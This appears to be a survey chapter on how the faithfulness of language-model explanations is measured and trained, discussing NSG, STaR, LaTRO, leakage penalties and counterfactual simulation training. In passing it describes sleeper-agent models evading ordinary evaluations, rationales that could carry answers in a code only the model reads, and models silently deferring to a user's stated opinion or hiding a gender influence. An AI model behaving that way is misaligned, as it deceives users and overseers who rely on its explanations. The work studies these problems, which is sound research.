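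The counterfactual input is another record from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as the patient's age. The moral dilemmas have no fixed features, so they needed a different procedure. The researchers used 1,000 pairs of inputs from each dataset, 7,000 in all. Most of the records describe real people, but the employee data is synthetic and the researchers generated the dilemmas with a program.

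Using existing records avoids impossible cases, where nobody can say what a faithful explanation should imply. An earlier method, which changes one feature at a time, produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

Five language models acted as readers, which the study calls *predictors*. Each predictor saw the original description, the explained model's answer and the new description. It predicted the model's answer to the new description once without the explanation and once with it. The score, *Normalized Simulatability Gain* or NSG, divides the gain by the room left for improvement:

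*NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)*

If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, NSG is 0.10 / 0.30 ≈ 0.33, so they remove a third of the errors. The same 10-point gain from a baseline of 0.85 would give 0.67. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no benefit, and a negative score means the explanations made predictions worse. Dividing by the baseline error rate makes it easier to compare readers with different baselines, but magnifies random variation when the baseline is close to 1.

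Explanations from all 18 models in the study helped the predictors, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%). The table shows six of the models, with all figures in percentages. The last column is the explained model's own accuracy on the six datasets with gold labels.

| Explained model | Predictors without explanations | Predictors with explanations | NSG | Model's own accuracy |
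|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 48.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 81.2 | 36.5 | 52.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 49.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 67.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 67.2 |

Gemma 3 4B had the highest NSG, although it was right only about half the time on questions with two possible answers. Readers could learn a good deal about Gemma from its explanations, but would have done badly if they had relied on them to diagnose heart disease. NSG rose steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models, but showed no clear trend with size among the proprietary ones.

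An extra experiment with the Qwen 3 family shows why the baseline has to include the original answer. When the researchers removed that answer from the baseline, the smallest model went from the lowest gain in the family to the highest. This model gives nearly the same answer to every record in a dataset, so a predictor that sees one of its answers can guess most of the others. If the baseline leaves out the original answer, the gain attributed to the explanation includes what the predictor could have guessed from the answer alone.

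NSG also varied widely by topic, which the averages don't show. It was 42.8% on the diabetes data but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where it was negative for all four Gemma 3 models (−30.4% for Gemma 3 12B) and the two smallest Qwen models. In a smaller test with questions about social stereotypes, the two models tested scored 2.9% and 9.4%. Two datasets are too few to establish a general pattern, but it is worrying that explanations revealed so little on subjects where people may have good reason to check why a model answered as it did.

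The size of the gain also depends on the predictor. The two strongest predictors gained about 5 points from explanations and the other three gained 11 or 12, though all five ranked the explained models in a similar order. Sia and colleagues warn that if a faithfulness score relies on an outside model, replacing that model can change the score even when the explained model and its explanation stay the same.

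Their own test uses no outside reader. For example, if the explanation is "The dog is an animal", they change "The dog is barking at the girl" to "The animal is barking at the girl" and check that the explained model still judges the sentence to be entailed. The method only works on explanations with a simple logical form, which is common in e-SNLI but unlikely in a paragraph about a patient's risk factors.

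### The same answer explained by another model

Part of the gain in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* came from correcting a bias in the predictors. When the explained model gave the same answer to both descriptions, predictors without explanations wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time. With explanations, this fell to between 12% and 20%. The researchers count this in the explanations' favour. But a note that the model rarely changes its answer might have had a similar effect without describing the model's reasons.

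The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much this could matter. A predictor's total gain has two parts:

*gain = share of answers that stayed the same × fall in false alarms + share that changed × rise in changes detected*

With explanations, Qwen3-32B's false-alarm rate as a predictor fell by 18.4 points and its accuracy rose by 11.9. If the explained models kept their answers on 65% of the pairs, fewer false alarms would contribute 0.65 × 18.4 ≈ 12 points, which is the whole gain, and the explanations would not have helped this predictor detect real changes. If the models kept their answers on half the pairs, fewer false alarms would account for 9.2 points of the gain and better detection of real changes for the other 2.7.

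The researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. This helps to separate the effect of having an explanation from the effect of having the model's own. The table shows the resulting NSG in per cent, averaged over the top three models in each family (Gemini 3 has only two in the study).

| Explained models | Own explanations | Other models' explanations | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
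|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a woman in an entry-level sales job would leave soon. GPT-5.2's explanation mainly cited her short time at the company. Claude's main reason was her low pay and junior position, given her age and education. In the counterfactual version, she has a postgraduate degree and has been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 switched to predicting that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's counterfactual answer when they had that model's own explanation, and got it wrong when they had the other model's.

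That example is unusually clean. In the table, explanations from other models provide between 88% and 95% of the benefit. If predictors start at around 72% accuracy, the remaining difference is only about 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points. The models may make similar judgments, so that one model's explanation is partly true of the others, or any competent discussion of the case may help a predictor. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, but an NSG of 35% clearly doesn't measure how much a model reveals about itself that an outsider couldn't have supplied.

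The difference is small but consistent, and the researchers attribute it to *privileged self-knowledge*, which is information a model has about itself that an outside observer lacks. A model's private reasoning text could explain some of the difference but not all of it, because the Gemma 3 models write no such text and still had an advantage. When the researchers swapped explanations between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2's advantage was 8.9 points with its reasoning turned off and between 4.7 and 6.6 points with it on.

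A more modest explanation also fits these results. GPT-5.2 may simply associate being a new employee with being likely to leave. This association would influence both its prediction and the reasons it gives, even if it has no access to how it made the prediction. The explanation would then be informative about GPT-5.2 without any introspection. GPT-5.2 might also have mentioned short tenure when explaining another model's answer.

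### Explanations that misled every predictor

An average gain doesn't show which explanations to trust, because it can hide correct predictions that explanations spoiled.

In the study, an explanation is *highly misleading* if all five predictors were wrong when given it. This happened for 15.1% of pairs with Qwen 3 0.6B and 12.9% with Gemma 3 1B. For the larger models listed, the rate was between about 6% and 9%, including 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

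The name is slightly too strong, because the predictors didn't have to be right without the explanation. Some may have been wrong either way. The explained model's randomness also contributes, because each model answered each question only once. To estimate its effect, the researchers asked two models the same questions repeatedly. A predictor that always knew the model's most common answer would have had an NSG of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, but the actual scores were about 35%. Randomness therefore accounts for some of the failures, but probably not most.

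In the clearest case, a self-driving car with failed brakes can either continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside the car, or swerve, killing four women who are crossing on a red signal. The two groups have the same occupations. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue. GPT-5.2 explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people, and Claude cited a principle against actively causing harm. When the researchers swapped the men and women, both models chose to swerve.

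Neither principle depends on gender, so a reader who believed either explanation would have predicted the same choice in both versions. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could explain the reversal in a single model. But both models reversed in the same direction, which makes it more likely that gender mattered, although neither gave it as a reason.

An explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married and worked as an executive earned more than $50,000. It gave her occupation as the main reason and mentioned the gender pay gap, but not her race or marital status. When the description changed to a divorced Black woman with the same job, it predicted that she earned less.

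The researchers found little sign in the income data that models generally hide their use of sensitive traits, though cases like this might suggest it. Changing a person's race, sex or age did not make a highly misleading explanation more likely, while changing their level of education made it about 1.5 times as likely. They conclude that most failures in their experiments reflect the difficulty of describing how relevant features affect a decision, not an attempt to conceal bias.

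A model's stated confidence offers a limited way to judge individual explanations. Explanations improved the predictors' accuracy by 11.9 points when the explained model reported high confidence and by 4.5 points when it reported low confidence. But the model's answers were correct less often at high confidence (57%) than at low confidence (68%), so high confidence was a better sign of an informative explanation than of a correct answer. The smaller open models did not show this pattern consistently, and only about 2% of cases were low confidence.

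### From prediction to process

Hong and Roth found the same kind of gain as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* but interpret it differently. They treat it as a sign that explanations can help users even if they are not strictly faithful, while *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* treats it as a measure of faithfulness. The disagreement is partly about words, but also about what the gain lets us infer about the process inside the model.

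A gain doesn't show that the explanation helped produce the answer. If it did show this, chains of thought should score higher than post-hoc rationales, which come too late to affect the answer. Chen and colleagues expected this advantage and didn't find it. In Hong and Roth's tests, post-hoc explanations did slightly better, raising the stronger reader's accuracy by 15.6 points, compared with 14.9 for chains of thought. For the Qwen 3 models, short explanations written for the user had a higher NSG than the models' reasoning text, which was more than five times as long. These results don't prove that the explanations were unfaithful, because a post-hoc account can still be accurate. But the score depends partly on how easily a reader can find the relevant information.

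An explanation can also be faithful without improving a predictor's accuracy. In one dilemma, the two outcomes differed only in the gender of the victims, and GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing arbitrarily because it had to choose. If that was true, the explanation was faithful but didn't help a predictor with the next case. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't assess such an explanation without asking the model the same question many times.

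Even accurate predictions leave the model's process uncertain, because different processes can give the same answers on every test input. Testing on real records makes this problem harder to avoid. Suppose a model judges employees by salary, but its explanation cites seniority. An experimenter could expose the mismatch by describing an executive with a very low salary. The researchers give this combination as an example of an unrealistic counterfactual, since it doesn't occur in the data. Excluding it makes sense if the goal is to predict ordinary behaviour, but then the test can't show which of the two features the model used.

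Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that existing tests of faithfulness measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with one another. A model's answers and explanations might always agree even if different parts of the model produce them. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Their paper predates NSG, but the argument also applies to NSG, which compares explanations with answers without examining the model's internal workings.

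They also ran several existing tests on the same 11 models, and the results varied widely. On e-SNLI, one version of LLaMA 2 counted as faithful in 1% of cases by one test and 65% by another. GPT-2 scored 100% on two tests and 0% on three others because it tended to ignore the researchers' edits, so it passed the tests that required the answer to stay the same and failed those that required it to change.

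Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure comes somewhat closer to the model's processing. It hides parts of the input to estimate how much each word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then checks whether the two patterns match. This resembles Wiegreffe and colleagues' test of influential input words. A match would show that the answer and the explanation depend on the same words, but not that the model uses those words as the explanation describes. Parcalabescu and Frank accept this and call theirs a measure of self-consistency too.

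The best reply is that people usually want explanations to know what a model will do. Sia and colleagues take this view, noting that even Jacovi and Goldberg consider a complete account of a model's reasoning impossible. On this view, a hospital that wants to know how a model treats older patients can learn something valuable from explanations that predict the model's answers, whichever internal parts produced them. NSG is also more useful to such users than a simple check for contradictions, because it measures how much the explanations add to what the original answer revealed.

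The reply is convincing as long as the model will face cases like those in the test, but much weaker if the model might behave differently elsewhere. Parcalabescu and Frank mention *sleeper agents*, models that behave normally until a trigger appears. Such a model could earn a high NSG by explaining its ordinary decisions well, and a set of ordinary patient records would never include the trigger. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* leaves open how explanations from models with no clear reason to mislead relate to those from models trying to hide their reasoning. It also cautions that an average score may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

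## What happens when models are trained to write useful rationales?

Researchers can use utility to train models as well as to grade their rationales. When only some of a model's rationales for a question lead it to the gold label, training can make those rationales more likely. Nobody has to write or judge rationales, so the method works on any dataset with gold labels.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built an early version of this and named it the Self-Taught Reasoner. They started with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, the 9,741 training questions in CommonsenseQA, and ten worked examples with rationales. Their procedure has five steps:

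1. The model reads the worked examples and a new question, then writes a rationale and an answer.
2. If the answer matches the gold label, the researchers keep the rationale.
3. If it doesn't, they show the model the question again with a mark beside the correct choice. The model writes a new rationale and answer, and they keep the rationale if the answer is now right.
4. They remove the marks from the questions and fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything they kept.
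5. The new model goes back to step 1, and the loop continues until accuracy stops rising.

GPT-J got 60.0% of the validation questions right after fine-tuning on answers alone, 68.8% after STaR without step 3, and 72.5% after STaR with all the steps. GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone. On the school maths problems in GSM8K, STaR raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.8% to 10.7%.

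The rationales from step 3 are post-hoc, because the model knew the answer when it wrote them. Step 4 uses them as chain-of-thought training data, "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint". These rationales made up about a tenth of the final CommonsenseQA training set.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

Zelikman and colleagues say their main assumption is that rationales leading to correct answers are better than those leading to incorrect ones. This may well be true on average, but a model can be right by luck. Suppose it answers 40 of 100 questions correctly through sound reasoning and guesses on the other 60. With five choices, it will guess about 12 correctly, so 12 of the 52 rationales kept for their correct answers (23%) contain bad reasoning. With two choices, it will guess about 30 correctly, and the share rises to 30 of 70 (43%). The researchers acknowledge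 that yes-or-no questions produce many poor rationales, and leave open how to filter them out.

An appendix to the paper lists bad rationales that led to correct answers. In one question, a squirrel runs up to its home, and the model has to say where a small dog is likely to be barking. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs, so the answer was "tree". Another question was what someone might get from learning about science. The model wrote that it would increase their knowledge, so the answer was "increased knowledge". This rationale is vacuous, but the filter accepts it just as it would a real reason.

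Step 3 can let through even worse rationales, because it compares the answer with the gold label but doesn't check whether the rationale supports the answer. In some experiments, the model saw marked answers during training and apparently learned that the marked choice was always right. When asked where Billy might have been while he waited for his wife to arrive from France, the model wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, and that the answer was therefore "train station", the gold label.

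Training seemed to make the rationales more plausible. Twenty crowd workers ranked rationales for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training, and they were 30% more likely to prefer the rationales it wrote after training.

Bad reasoning also reduced accuracy. The researchers sampled more varied rationales to collect more correct answers, but this let in more rationales that reached the right answer by luck, and models trained on them did worse. On addition problems, the written working eventually became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

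### Rewarding answers and their probabilities

Zelikman and colleagues show that their filter approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, now a common way to train reasoning models, uses the same kind of reward. A program checks the final answer, for example by comparing it with a reference or running tests on code. The basic update is:

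*update = average of [reward × gradient of log P(rationale, answer | question)]*

The reward applies to the whole text, so every step in a successful attempt becomes more likely. For example, suppose a model has to work out how many eggs are left unbroken when five break out of three boxes of twelve. One attempt might contain the steps 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 5 = 31. Another might contain 3 × 12 = 38 and 38 − 5 = 31, two mistakes that cancel out. Both earn the full reward. A third attempt with 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 5 = 32 earns nothing, although its first step is right.

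The average of this reward is the model's accuracy with rationales, which is the first term in the formula for utility. The second term, accuracy without rationales, doesn't depend on what the model writes. So if the reader stays fixed, the rationales that maximise the reward also maximise utility.

The match is even closer when the reward is a probability. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners*, introduced a method called LaTRO, short for latent reasoning optimization. (This is a third Chen, who worked on neither REV nor counterfactual simulatability.) The model writes several rationales for a question without seeing the answer. The reward for each is the log-probability that the same model then assigns to the reference answer:

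*LaTRO reward = log P(reference answer | question, rationale)*

*utility = log P(gold label | question, rationale) − log P(gold label | question)*

LaTRO compares each rationale's reward with the average reward of the other rationales for the same question. The second term of utility is the same for all of them, so it cancels. Suppose that the model gives "have fun" a probability of 0.4 from the hamburger question alone, and then writes three rationales. With logarithms in base 2, the scores are:

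| Probability of "have fun" with the rationale | LaTRO reward | Utility in bits | Lead over the other two, by either score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.32 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | −1.32 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −2.32 | −1 | −1.5 |

The last column determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each rationale, and it is the same for both scores. LaTRO therefore trains models to write rationales with high utility, apart from a penalty for moving too far from the original model's writing.

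The reader also changes, however, because it is the model being trained. Another part of LaTRO's update trains the model to give the reference answer after whatever rationale it has just written. The reward can therefore rise because the rationales improve, or because the model gets better at reaching the right answer from poor ones. Chen and colleagues describe these as two kinds of learning and count both as benefits. Both improve accuracy, but only the first makes the rationales more useful to other readers. Training the writer and reader together also makes it possible for rationales to signal the answer in a code that only the model can decode, a risk shared by Jethani and colleagues' selectors and predictors.

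Across three models, LaTRO raised accuracy on GSM8K by an average of 12.5% over the original models and 9.6% over ordinary fine-tuning. Those figures can't show which kind of learning was responsible. Testing the rationales on a reader that hadn't trained on them would give a better idea.

None of these rewards corrects for leakage. The model can't copy an answer it hasn't seen, but if it guesses correctly and writes only "The answer is have fun", it can get as high a reward as it would for giving a good reason.

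### A game with a penalty for leakage

Hase and colleagues tried a different reward in 2020, as part of their work on leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). They trained two T5 models together. One answered questions and explained its answers, while the other, the *simulator*, tried to predict those answers. In the version that used reinforcement learning, the reward for an explanation was:

*reward = α × P(model's answer | question, explanation) − (1 − α) × P(model's answer | explanation)*

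The first term rewards simulatability, and the second penalizes leakage. The penalty is large when the simulator can predict the answer without the question. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. Only the explanations were trained on this reward, so the model couldn't increase it by changing its answers to make them easier to predict.

The penalty works well against explanations that merely state the answer. If α is 0.5 and the simulator is certain of the answer both with and without the question, the reward is 0. If the simulator instead assigns the answer a probability of 0.9 with the question and 0.4 without it, the reward is 0.25.

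The reward works less well when a good reason also gives the answer away. Suppose the simulator gives "have fun" a probability of 0.9 when it sees the hamburger sentence with the question and 0.8 when it sees the sentence alone, for a reward of 0.05. If it would give "have fun" a probability of 0.6 from the question alone and one third with no information, an empty explanation earns more, 0.13. Raising α to 0.8 makes the hamburger sentence earn more than the empty explanation, but the sentence's 0.56 is then less than the 0.60 earned by the bare answer. With these made-up probabilities, the sentence earns the most only if α is between about 0.61 and 0.67.

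A model's choice of words is discrete, so the simulator's error can't pass back through it in the usual way. Hase and colleagues therefore tried two training methods, one that approximated the missing gradient and one that used reinforcement learning. They also tuned α. The table shows LAS scores in points.

| When the model explains | Dataset | Before the game | Approximate gradient | Reinforcement learning |
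|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without seeing its answer | e-SNLI | −15.8 | −10.1 | −10.8 |
| Without seeing its answer | CommonsenseQA | −7.1 | −6.3 | −5.0 |
| After seeing its answer | e-SNLI | 4.3 | 3.0 | −0.6 |
| After seeing its answer | CommonsenseQA | −1.3 | 3.1 | −9.2 |

Of the four changes from the approximate gradient, only the improvement in the first row was statistically significant, and that score was still far below zero. The game did reduce leakage in some cases. In the last row, the approximate gradient lowered the share of leaking explanations from 85.6% to 75.2%. Reinforcement learning was unstable, and the researchers advise caution in interpreting its results. They also warn that joint training may widen the gap between how people and models understand explanations.

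The weak results may be due more to the training methods of 2020 than to the objective. But even a perfect LAS score would have shown only that the explanations revealed the answers the model had already given.

### Rewarding predictions about changed inputs

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) based the reward on whether a simulator can predict the model's answers to other inputs. The simulator receives a question, the model's chain of thought and its answer, and predicts how the model will answer a changed version of the question. The chain of thought counts as faithful if the prediction is right. A second simulator predicts from the original answer alone, the same kind of baseline that Normalized Simulatability Gain uses.

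In the main experiments, the original question contains a *cue*, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks a certain answer is right, and the changed version leaves it out. A faithful chain of thought should indicate that the cue changed the answer if and only if it did. The researchers don't try to stop the model from following cues. A model that gives a wrong answer because of the professor's opinion, and says so in its chain of thought, can earn the full reward, although its rationale would probably have negative utility.

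When a chain of thought fails the test, the model rewrites it to state the cue's influence. It has up to ten attempts to write a version that lets the simulator predict correctly. Training then makes the successful texts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last doughnut, which her husband had been saving, and the prompt adds that the user thinks the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, answered "no" without attributing the answer to the user's opinion. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answered "no". The second response lets a reader correctly predict that the model answers "yes" when the prompt leaves out the user's opinion.

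The cues used in training changed gpt-oss-120b's answers to questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, about 35% of the time. A simulator that always predicted no influence would therefore be right 65% of the time without detecting a single case. Hase and Potts instead use a score that requires both detecting real influence and avoiding false alarms:

*G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)*

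A simulator that never predicts influence has a G-mean of zero. Training raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On sentence pairs like those in e-SNLI, the simulator detected 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. The simulator that saw only the answers did about as well as before, so the improvement came from the chains of thought. The best alternative prompts, including one that described the test to the model, scored at least 25 points lower on MMLU.

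This is good evidence that training can make a model disclose an influence it used to omit. The gains also carried over to six cues the model had not seen in training. But like STaR's step 3 rationales, the rewritten texts weren't the reasoning that produced the original answers. The model may have learned to describe the deference it already had, or to defer in writing when it used to defer in some other way. Either would make the chain of thought a better guide to its answers.

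Results were much weaker when another language model wrote the changed questions, for example by asking about a different substance or replacing "most" with "least". The researchers kept only questions on which the simulator and the model would disagree, so the simulator couldn't succeed by assuming the model shared its own views. Training raised the simulator's accuracy by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the advantage from seeing the chain of thought grew only from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0. On the other two, the model's answers became more predictable but its chains of thought did not become more informative. There was no improvement on MMLU.

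The gains from training with cues did not transfer to these general questions, and they barely transferred to cues *against* an answer, such as a note marking a choice as incorrect. In an experiment with a Qwen 3 model, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. Hase and Potts suspect this is partly because language models are known to have trouble with negation.

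### Training on one faithfulness metric

A model trained on a score that rewards only part of faithfulness may improve only on that part. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using a framework called FaithMATE. (They are a different team from the Sun and colleagues who trained T5 readers.) For each question, they sampled several chains of thought, scored them with one metric, and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring one. They then evaluated the trained model with other metrics as well.

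Four of the metrics come from Lanham and colleagues' tests. Three reward a large drop in the original answer's probability when the experimenter cuts the reasoning short, inserts a mistake or replaces the text with filler. The fourth rewards an unchanged probability when the experimenter paraphrases the reasoning. A fifth metric makes the model forget the knowledge behind one step at a time and counts how often its answer changes. A sixth, used only for testing, is Parcalabescu and Frank's comparison of influential input words.

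The researchers trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on OpenBookQA and LogiQA, a set of logic questions. Among the first four metrics, training on one improved another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. If the metrics had nothing in common, we would expect about 36 improvements by chance on each dataset, so they do share something. But in about a third of cases, making a model more faithful by one test didn't make it more faithful by another.

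The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's scores on OpenBookQA. Higher is better in the first three score columns, and closer to zero is better in the last.

| Training | Cut short | Mistake | Filler | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| On the mistake test | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| On the paraphrase test | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |
| Merged: cut-short and filler tests | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.380 | −0.040 |

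Training on the mistake test nearly doubled the model's score on that test, left the cut-short score about the same and made the paraphrase score worse. The last row shows a model that combines the changes from two separate training runs. It did far better on the three tests that reward a changed answer, but worse on the one that rewards a stable answer. One possible reason is that the training partly made the model easier to sway, even when the new text meant the same thing.

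Sun and colleagues recommend the forgetting test as the most reliable target because training on it improved the other metrics more consistently. The published counts support this only modestly. Training on the forgetting test improved other metrics in 47 of 55 cases (85%), and training on the other metrics improved the forgetting score in 40 of 48 (83%). The first count also leaves out one model and training method on LogiQA. The size of the gains supports the recommendation better, since training on some of the other metrics improved the forgetting score much less than training on the forgetting test itself.

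The researchers claim only that training reveals how these metrics are related, not that any of them is valid. Zaman and Srivastava's tests with edited facts suggest that several of them are poor at identifying faithful explanations. Training a model on one of these scores therefore carries a similar risk to training it on utility, because the model learns to satisfy the test. Counterfactual Simulation Training's failure to transfer from one kind of changed question to another suggests that it carries this risk too. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes the FaithMATE experiments, Sun (2026) argues that no single metric is sufficient across all tasks.

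### Do rewards for correct answers lower faithfulness?

Rewarding correct answers doesn't require rationales to be faithful, but that alone doesn't show that the reward makes them less faithful. The most direct evidence that it does comes from Han and colleagues, who found that faithfulness fell by 10 to 14 points in two model families, MiMo and Olmo 3, when reinforcement learning followed training on written-out reasoning.

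These comparisons are fairly well controlled because each pair of models has roughly the same design and pretraining. The test also covered similar shares of the questions before and after training (74% and 72% for MiMo, 70% and 73% for Olmo 3). But Han and colleagues compared published models instead of running the training themselves, so they couldn't repeat it or change only the reward. Two model families are also a small sample.

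Reinforcement learning for correct answers doesn't always lower the score by much. A third MiMo model, trained with reinforcement learning but without the earlier training on written-out reasoning, scored 58.7%, almost the same as the base model's 59.3%. This comparison is less reliable because the test covered 54% of the questions for one model and 69% for the other.

Some of the decline may come from the measure, which gives a model a lower score for openly correcting an inserted mistake. Training for correct answers could make models better at recovering from errors, which would lower their scores without making their reasoning less honest. However, most failures in the study involved inconsistency, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

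Han and colleagues suggest that the rewards cause the inconsistency because they cover the format and the final answer but not whether the reasoning is coherent. The conjecture is reasonable, but their evidence for it is thin. They applied a published reward for step-by-step formatting to the outputs of four models and found a slightly higher average for inconsistent responses (0.67) than for consistent ones (0.63). In two of the four models, the consistent responses scored higher. The comparison shows that this reward doesn't detect inconsistency, but it doesn't show that training on the reward causes inconsistency.

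On some tasks, a reward for correct answers should favour sound reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues found that in addition problems, a mistake in the written working nearly always led to a wrong answer, so their filter for correct answers removed most of the bad working. GPT-J could hardly add two-digit numbers before training, so it is unlikely that it already knew the sums and wrote the working for show. On five-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it could guess or use a shortcut, and the filter was much less selective. Even the addition result calls for caution, because the models in the maze experiments with swapped traces were accurate after writing searches of the wrong maze.

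Reinforcement learning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. When Hase and Potts used it without rewriting, with the simulator's predictions as the reward, chains of thought became more informative about cues. This method was slower than rewriting and reached a G-mean of about 67% on new cues, compared with 81% for rewriting. It also lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 to 187 words.

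Training for faithfulness has not reduced accuracy much so far. Counterfactual Simulation Training usually lowered it by 1 or 2 points, while FaithMATE raised it by an average of 6 to 8 points on OpenBookQA and hardly changed it on LogiQA. Hase and Potts expect that adding a reward for correct answers would recover the small loss in their experiments. They didn't test this, so we don't know whether rationales trained with that added reward would still state that the model had followed a cue.
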